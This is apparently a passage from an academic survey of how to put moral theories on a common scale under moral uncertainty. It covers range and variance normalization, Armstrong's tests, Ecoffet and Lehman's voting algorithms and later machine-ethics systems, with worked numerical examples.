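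The proof assumes that the agent knows very little. Its prior beliefs about S must be smooth, allow for near-ties, and stay the same if we swap the options' labels. The chance that one option is available must not depend on which others are. Real agents know more, such as that nearly all moral theories rank torture below a white lie. A tie between those two is therefore very unlikely, and a large gap between them adds to a theory's variance but has little effect on decisions. An agent that knew which pairs of options its other theories nearly tied on could measure influence better by giving those pairs more weight.

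Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that variance is the best statistical normalization because it is the only one that both arguments can support. That is a reason to prefer it, but each argument supports a different method under other assumptions that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider reasonable. Leicht (2023) interprets equal say differently, giving every theory the same total choiceworthiness to spread across the options, as in elections where each voter distributes a fixed number of votes.

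### Armstrong's tests

Armstrong worked on the problem with the same three philosophers but came to a different view. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison* (2018), he wrote that "in a certain sense, this work failed," because no method was better than the others in every way. He found that range normalization, which he considered the crudest method, had the best formal properties.

Armstrong compares policies, which are rules that fix what an agent does in every state it may reach. He represents each theory as a utility function and scores a policy by the expected utility of following it. He then normalizes these scores over all the agent's policies, treating the policies as equally likely unless there is a reason not to. He considers five of the six methods, leaving out median deviation, and gives three tests that distinguish them.

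| Test | Range | Max-mean | Mean-min | Variance | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation symmetry | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Cloned policies | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Indistinguishable worlds | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Negation symmetry requires a utility function and its negative to have the same scale. Max-mean and mean-min fail this requirement because they treat mirror images differently.

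The test of cloned policies requires the scale to stay the same when the agent adds a policy that every theory scores exactly like an existing one. An example from MacAskill and colleagues' book shows how variance normalization fails. One theory scores options A, B, C and D at 18, 16, 6 and 0, and another scores them at 10, 4, 4 and 22. Both sets of scores have a variance of 54. If the agent counts D twice, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, so it must shrink the second theory's scores by about 5% relative to the first's. With credence 0.39 in the first theory, the agent chooses D before the change and A after it. Range normalization passes because a duplicate cannot change the best or worst score.

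Giving each copy of D half of D's weight would solve this problem, as it did for exact duplicates under the Borda rule. The agent would then need a weight for every option. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take these weights from the agent's fundamental prior, its credences before it has any evidence. If the weights came from its current credences, the exchange rate between theories would change whenever it learned something.

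Armstrong was more worried about indistinguishable worlds. Suppose an agent will face one of two equally likely choices, one that matters only on theory T and one that matters only on theory U. In each choice, one option scores 1 and the other 0. Over the agent's four policies, both theories have a standard deviation of 0.25. Now suppose that before making the U choice, the agent will see whether a distant star looks slightly red or slightly blue, with equal probability. The colour is morally irrelevant on both theories, but the agent's policy can now specify one option for red and the other for blue. These mixed policies have intermediate scores on U, so the standard deviation on U falls to 0.18 and variance normalization scales U up by 41%. With 100 equally likely shades, it would scale U up tenfold.

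Range normalization is unaffected, because the best policy still takes the best option whatever the colour, and the worst policy still takes the worst. Max-mean and mean-min normalization are also unaffected, because the average over all policies also stays the same.

Variance fails this test if it is calculated over whole policies, as in Armstrong's version. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to calculate it within each decision and then average over the decisions the agent might face. Their version passes because splitting a decision into two identical ones, each with half the probability, does not change that average.

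Using policies also weakens the case against range normalization. Suppose Sophie's best and worst policies differ by 1,000 lives under utilitarianism and by 1,000 lies under the ban, which counts every lie equally. Range normalization then makes one lie as bad as one death, so at 1% credence in the ban she should lie to save her family. The ban outweighed utilitarianism in the original case because the range under utilitarianism included results far beyond anything Sophie could expect to bring about.

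### Choosing a baseline

Although range passed all three tests, Armstrong preferred max-mean. The mean is what the agent can expect from a random policy, and the maximum is what it can expect from the best one. An agent's job is to get from the mean to the maximum. He saw no clear reason why the worst possible policy should matter, and suspected that including it would leave the agent open to extortion.

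*Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (2019) explains the methods in terms of what someone with a given utility function would pay to take control of a decision, where paying means accepting a loss of utility outside the decision. Range normalization sets the unit to what they would pay to take over from an enemy who wants the worst result for them. Max-mean uses what they would pay to take over from a random process, and mean-min uses what they would pay to replace the enemy with that process. Mean difference uses the average amount they would pay to move from the worse of two random outcomes to the better. Variance does not fit this framework because it depends on squared utility.

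A commenter on Armstrong's 2018 post suggested setting the scale with actual money, giving one dollar the same value on every theory, so that extreme and unlikely policies wouldn't set it. The commenter saw that this could give strange results for theories on which money hardly matters, and suggested using a small share of everything the agent owns instead. Armstrong objected that the value of one more dollar is a local property, so two nearly identical utility functions could get very different weights. The commenter replied that most real decisions are about local changes.

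The commenter later found a more serious flaw. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in one theory and 0.4 in another, and the value of spending on each is the logarithm of the amount spent. If the agent starts with an even split, an extra dollar has equal value on both theories, and MEC recommends a split of 60 to 40. At that split, an extra dollar is worth more on the second theory, so the agent must scale that theory down to make the values equal again. The recommended split then becomes 69 to 31, then 77 to 23, and the second theory's share shrinks toward zero as the process repeats. The commenter still thought the method was reasonable for learning a person's values, but not for moral uncertainty.

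By September 2019, Armstrong was also dissatisfied with the random policy. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, he pointed out that what counts as random is unclear. If option A leads to twenty further choices and option B to none, a random policy might treat them as two equally likely options or as twenty-one. It may also include actions that no theory would recommend. He replaced it with a random dictator, which picks a theory with probability equal to the agent's credence in it and follows that theory's best policy. Each theory's unit is the difference between what its best policy would achieve and what the random dictator would achieve on average. Neither duplicate options nor irrelevant differences between worlds affect this unit.

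The drawback is that credence counts twice. In the original trolley case, the random dictator pushes with probability 0.6 and does nothing with probability 0.4. Its average score is 1.6 below the best under utilitarianism and 2.4 below the best under deontology. Dividing by these gaps makes a utilitarian unit worth 1.5 deontological ones. MEC then multiplies by the credences again, so utilitarianism gets 2.25 times the weight of deontology with only 1.5 times the credence. The agent still switches in this case. With credence 0.7 in utilitarianism it would push, whereas all six statistical methods would have it switch. A group of similar theories also gains extra weight, because the random dictator often follows a policy that suits all of them. Armstrong was unsure how serious this was, and the fixes he considered would have made the scale jump in some cases.

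## Computing a common scale inside an artificial agent

To use any of these rescalings, a machine needs four inputs: a score for every option on every theory, a credence in each theory, a set of choices to normalize over with a weight on each, and a statistic such as the range or the variance. The statistic can be computed in a line of code. Designers can choose the credences themselves or take them from a survey. Scores are harder to get, but each theory implies what its scores should measure, such as deaths or broken promises. No theory implies which choices belong in the set or how much weight each should get, yet the exchange rate between theories depends on both.

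### One decision or all of them

Narrow normalization rescales the theories within a single decision, so the agent needs only the scores of the available options. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prove that every narrow method can lead an agent to make cyclical choices, and give an example with three theories.

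| Theory | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| S | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| T | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When there are two options, a narrow method makes the gap between them the same size on every theory, so the agent picks the option favored by theories with more total credence. B beats A by 0.7 to 0.3, C beats B by 0.7 to 0.3, and A beats C by 0.6 to 0.4, which forms a cycle. The method doesn't account for the gap between A and C being the largest gap on R but only half the largest gap on S and T. If the agent kept the units in the table for every choice, the expected scores would be 0.9 for A, 1.0 for B and 1.1 for C, and there would be no cycle.

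Broad normalization rescales the theories once, over all the decisions the agent might face. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer it because it avoids these cycles and lets a decision matter more on one theory than on another. Telling a lie may be minor for a utilitarian and grave for a Kantian, but a narrow method gives the two theories equal stakes in every decision.

The agent then needs a probability for every set of options it might ever face, and small errors can matter. Sophie's choice under variance normalization could depend on whether extreme options made up 4 in 10¹⁶ of the total, a proportion nobody could estimate. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that agents will often lack such knowledge. They reply that they are offering a criterion of rightness, a standard for which choice is correct, and that what rule an agent should try to follow is a separate question. Separating the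 two is reasonable in philosophy, but a machine still needs a rule to follow.

### Plans that are worse on every theory

Narrow methods have another problem when credences change. Gustafsson imagines an agent with credence 0.5 in each of two theories. It is about to read a paper that will raise its credence in one of them, say to 0.6, but it doesn't know which. It will then choose between a safe option, worth 4 on both theories, and a risky one, worth 5 on the theory the paper supports and 1 on the other.

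My Favourite Theory, the Borda rule and narrow range and variance normalization all choose the risky option, because with two options they follow the theory with more credence. The agent therefore knows in advance that it will take the risk whichever theory the paper supports. If the first theory is true, the chance that the paper supports it is 0.6, so the plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on that theory, while always playing safe is worth 4. The same calculation applies to the second theory, so the agent follows a plan that is worse than always playing safe on both theories. The stakes here oddly depend on which theory the paper supports, but Gustafsson gives a longer case without that feature, in which the two plans are worth 5.3 and 6.

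MEC with a fixed exchange rate avoids the trap. Suppose a unit on the second theory is worth k units on the first. The agent takes the risk only if k is below 0.5 when the paper supports the first theory, and only if k is above 2 when it supports the second. No value of k meets both conditions, so the agent never takes the risk both times. Gustafsson points out that even an arbitrary exchange rate gives this protection, as long as the agent never changes it.

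Broad normalization over a fixed prior produces such a rate, so the argument does not apply to it. Gustafsson also objects to broad methods because there seem to be infinitely many possible options, which leaves Borda scores undefined, and because total utilitarianism has no best possible option to set the top of its range. A prior can avoid these infinities, but Gustafsson finds it implausible that what an agent should do now depends on the probabilities it started with. That objection seems weaker for a machine, since its designer has to fix some scale before the machine acts.

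An agent could also normalize once, over all the plans open to it at the start, and keep the result. This also avoids the dominated plan, but it lets options that the agent can no longer reach affect what it does. Armstrong's normalization over policies is similar. With range normalization, a machine would need only the values of the best and worst policies on each theory, which it could find by solving two ordinary optimization problems for each theory. It would still need to know how likely it was to meet each situation.

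### Variance voting

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) produced the first working algorithms. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward. Their algorithms replace the single reward with a separate choiceworthiness score for each moral theory.

Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total choiceworthiness, on theory i, that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its usual policy from then on. Let μᵢ(s) be the average of Qᵢ over the actions available in that state. Under variance voting, the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

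V(s, a) = C₁ × (Q₁(s, a) − μ₁(s)) / σ₁ + … + Cₙ × (Qₙ(s, a) − μₙ(s)) / σₙ

where Cᵢ is the credence in theory i. To get σᵢ, the program calculates the variance of Qᵢ over the actions in each state, averages it over the states the agent visits, and takes the square root. Earlier work on variance normalization had not settled which variance to use when one choice leads to another.

The agent can estimate all of these quantities as it learns, but the definition is circular. The policy determines which states the agent visits, those states determine the exchange rate, and the exchange rate determines the policy. The variances settled down in Ecoffet and Lehman's main experiments, but the researchers also construct a case in which the variances cannot settle. The agent gives two theories equal credence. The first rates going right 100 points above going left, and the second rates going left 100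 points above going right. If the agent goes left, its next options differ by 4 points on the first theory and 20 on the second. The average variances are then 1,252 and 1,300, so a point on the first theory counts for slightly more, and the agent should have gone right. If it goes right, the next options differ by 20 points on the first theory and 4 on the second, so it should have gone left. Training would switch between left and right forever. Choosing at random would be stable, and Ecoffet and Lehman outline an algorithm that they expect would find that policy.

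Each theory's scores must also account for other theories' influence on the agent's later actions. In one environment, the agent must lie to a guard before it can push a man in front of the trolley. A standard learning method calculates the utilitarian scores as if the push will follow, so the agent often tells the lie, but the push is then outvoted and the lie achieves nothing. Ecoffet and Lehman largely prevent this by learning the scores from the actions the agent actually takes.

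### How training sets the exchange rate

In Ecoffet and Lehman's simplest environment, the agent can let a trolley hit X people or switch it onto a track where it will hit one. Utilitarianism scores these options at -X and -1, and deontology at 0 and -1. X varies between 1 and 10 during training. They found that variance voting responds to the stakes, with the agent switching more often as X rises.

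It can do this because σ is an average over many episodes with different values of X. If we treat each episode as a single choice, σ is 2.6 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology, which makes a deontological unit worth 5.2 people. With credence 0.6 in utilitarianism, the agent switches when X is above about 4.5. If X had varied between 1 and 100 instead, a deontological unit would be worth 57 people, and the agent would do nothing even with 39 people on the track. The theories and credences are the same in both cases, so the designer sets the exchange rate by choosing the range of training accidents, perhaps without noticing.

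### Voting with a budget

Ecoffet and Lehman's other algorithm, Nash voting, needs no common scale. A separate learner represents each theory and gets the same budget of votes for each episode. At every step, the learners spend votes for or against each action. The program multiplies each learner's votes by the credence in its theory and adds the results, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. Training aims at a Nash equilibrium, in which no learner could do better on its own theory by changing only its own strategy.

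In the simplest environment, the theory with more credence won whatever the value of X. A learner with only one decision to influence has no reason to save votes, so it uses them all even when little is at stake. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row and did not know the stakes of the second, the learners saved some votes if the first had low stakes.

Nash voting also failed to produce compromises. In the earlier trolley case, where the agent can push, switch or do nothing, it almost always pushed or did nothing under Nash voting. Under variance voting, it switched when the credences were close enough. With five people at risk, and the whole case treated as one choice, it would switch at any credence in utilitarianism between 0.25 and 0.75. Nash voting was also harder to train, and its decisions often kept changing. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest, but did not test, that a learner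 might create emergencies for its rivals to make them use up their votes.

The two algorithms are closely related. Suppose each learner has to vote in line with its theory's real scores and can choose only their unit and zero, and each vote uses up its square from the learner's budget. A learner then gets the most from its budget by dividing its scores by σ, which gives variance voting. The proof assumes that the agent visits the same states whatever the learners do. That is not generally true, so the exchange rate and the policy can keep changing in response to each other.

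### An option that no theory favours

Variance voting has a more serious weakness. Ecoffet and Lehman add a "doomsday" action to the simplest environment, and both theories rank it far below the other two actions. The table shows the scores with five people at risk and each theory's standard deviation with and without the new action.

| Theory | Credence | Switch | Do nothing | Doomsday | Standard deviation without doomsday | Standard deviation with doomsday |
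|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.6 | -1 | -5 | -300 | 2.0 | 140.0 |
| Deontology | 0.4 | -1 | 0 | -10 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

When the case is treated as a single choice, switching leads by 0.6 × 4/2 − 0.4 × 1/0.5 = 0.4 without doomsday. With doomsday, the lead becomes 0.6 × 4/140 − 0.4 × 1/4.5, or about −0.07, so the agent does nothing and the trolley hits five people. The extra action raises the value of a deontological unit from 4 people to 31, and the agent would now switch only if at least 22 people were at risk. Range normalization also reverses the choice, because it raises the unit from 4 people to about 30.

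Ecoffet and Lehman found the same effect in their environment, but Nash voting was unaffected. The agent could ignore any action that is worse than another on every theory, but a third theory that favoured doomsday would bring that action back into the calculation, however little credence the theory had. They also suggest counting only the actions that the current policy takes, but leave this to future work.

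Broad normalization reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the agent always faces this same choice, but sometimes with the doomsday action available. If that action were available in more than about 1 in 3,800 decisions, broad variance normalization would have the agent do nothing even when it was unavailable. A designer would therefore need a good estimate of how often the machine will be able to cause a catastrophe.

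### Systems trained on human judgments

Bogosian's *Implementation of Moral Uncertainty in Intelligent Machines* (2017) suggested rescaling theories over a fixed set of choices but gave no working algorithm. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki, 2023) describes the proposal and builds a version of it. In Bogosian's proposal, the machine would divide each theory's scores by their standard deviation over a "general set" of representative actions and then combine them, much as in MacAskill and colleagues' single-step procedure. The general set is meant to show whether a given action is important or trivial on each theory. Takeshita and colleagues thought it too difficult to select such a set, so they normalized over the available options instead, which makes their system narrow and exposes it to cycles. With two options and equal credences, the system picks the option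 that two of its three theories prefer, however strongly the third disagrees.

They trained copies of the language model DeBERTa on examples labelled for utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. They gave the three theories equal weight because a survey had found that philosophers supported them about equally. They report that the combined judgments agreed to some extent with common-sense morality and were at least as appropriate as those of existing methods.

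The scores themselves are doubtful, though. The people who labelled the utilitarian examples rated only the well-being of the person described, whereas utilitarianism counts everyone affected. The deontological score is the model's probability that an action is permissible, which doesn't measure how wrong the action is. A small lie and a murder could get the same score if the model classifies both as wrong with equal confidence.

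Kuilman and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, avoided cardinal scores by using Borda voting. Their data came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people chose whom a self-driving car should hit. They wrote six principles, such as saving the most human lives or sparing pedestrians who are crossing legally, and counted how often each of 51,122 people chose in line with each principle. These counts determined how many of the 100 delegates in an imaginary parliament each principle got. Every dilemma had only two options, so the Borda rule differed from majority voting mainly in how it handled principles that favoured neither. The Borda rule worked well on average, but the results depended heavily on how the team had formulated the principles. They concluded that designers should use such methods with caution.

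### More recent approaches

The planner in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) uses a ranking of moral theories instead of credences and a common scale. The people responsible for the system set the ranking, and a higher theory takes priority over a lower one. The planner compares theories of equal rank by argument. For each possible outcome of a policy, it checks whether the agent would have reason to regret its choice because another policy could have turned out better and had looked better beforehand.

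In their example, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and can either wait for a delivery or steal some from his neighbour, Carla. If each death counts as -10, the expected utility is -8.4 for waiting and -5 for stealing. Maximizing expected utility therefore favours stealing, while a ban on stealing favours waiting. If the two theories have equal rank and we count one regret per theory, stealing leads to regret with probability 1, because it always breaks the ban. Waiting leads to regret with probability 0.84, the chance that Hal dies. The planner therefore chooses to wait. It would still wait if each death counted as -10,000, because the size of a loss does not affect whether the agent regrets it. The method avoids a common scale by counting a regretted theft and a regretted death equally.

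Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, keep MEC but adjust the credences to the situation. A robot short of time and computing power may predict consequences badly, so they reduce its credence in utilitarianism separately for each action. They explicitly leave aside how to assign the choiceworthiness scores.

In a case from Szabo and Modgil, a robot in a burning hospital can save either a supply of insulin in the left-hand room or a patient in the right-hand room. Under act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, left scores 1 and right scores 0. Under a two-level utilitarianism, which follows simple rules where it has them, left scores 4 and right scores 3. Left scores higher under both theories, but the robot's credences in them differ by room. They are 0.6 and 0.4 for the left-hand room and 0.13 and 0.87 for the right-hand room, so the expected scores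 are 2.2 and 2.61, and the robot chooses the right-hand room. Szabo and Modgil defend this result as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

The result also depends on an arbitrary zero. Subtracting 3 from both of the second theory's scores changes none of its judgments, but the expected scores become 1 and 0, and the robot goes left. When credences differ between actions, the theories must share a zero as well as a unit, so the question Szabo and Modgil set aside matters even more for their method than for ordinary MEC.

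Large language models could perhaps supply the scores, since they can assess situations that no designer foresaw, but a common scale would then be only as stable as the models' judgments. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) tested nine leading models on three dilemmas, including one in which an agent monitoring a chemical leak must decide whether to intervene without approval. They wrote each dilemma at five levels of severity, worded the same facts five ways at each level, and ran each version 100 times. At a single level of severity, rewording alone changed how often a model took a given action by up to 99 percentage points, and no model was consistent across all three dilemmas. The study tested overall decisions and did not ask for separate scores under different theories or try to put such scores on a common scale. Normalization would require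 more of the models than this test did, because the relative sizes of the gaps between options would have to stay the same across wordings.
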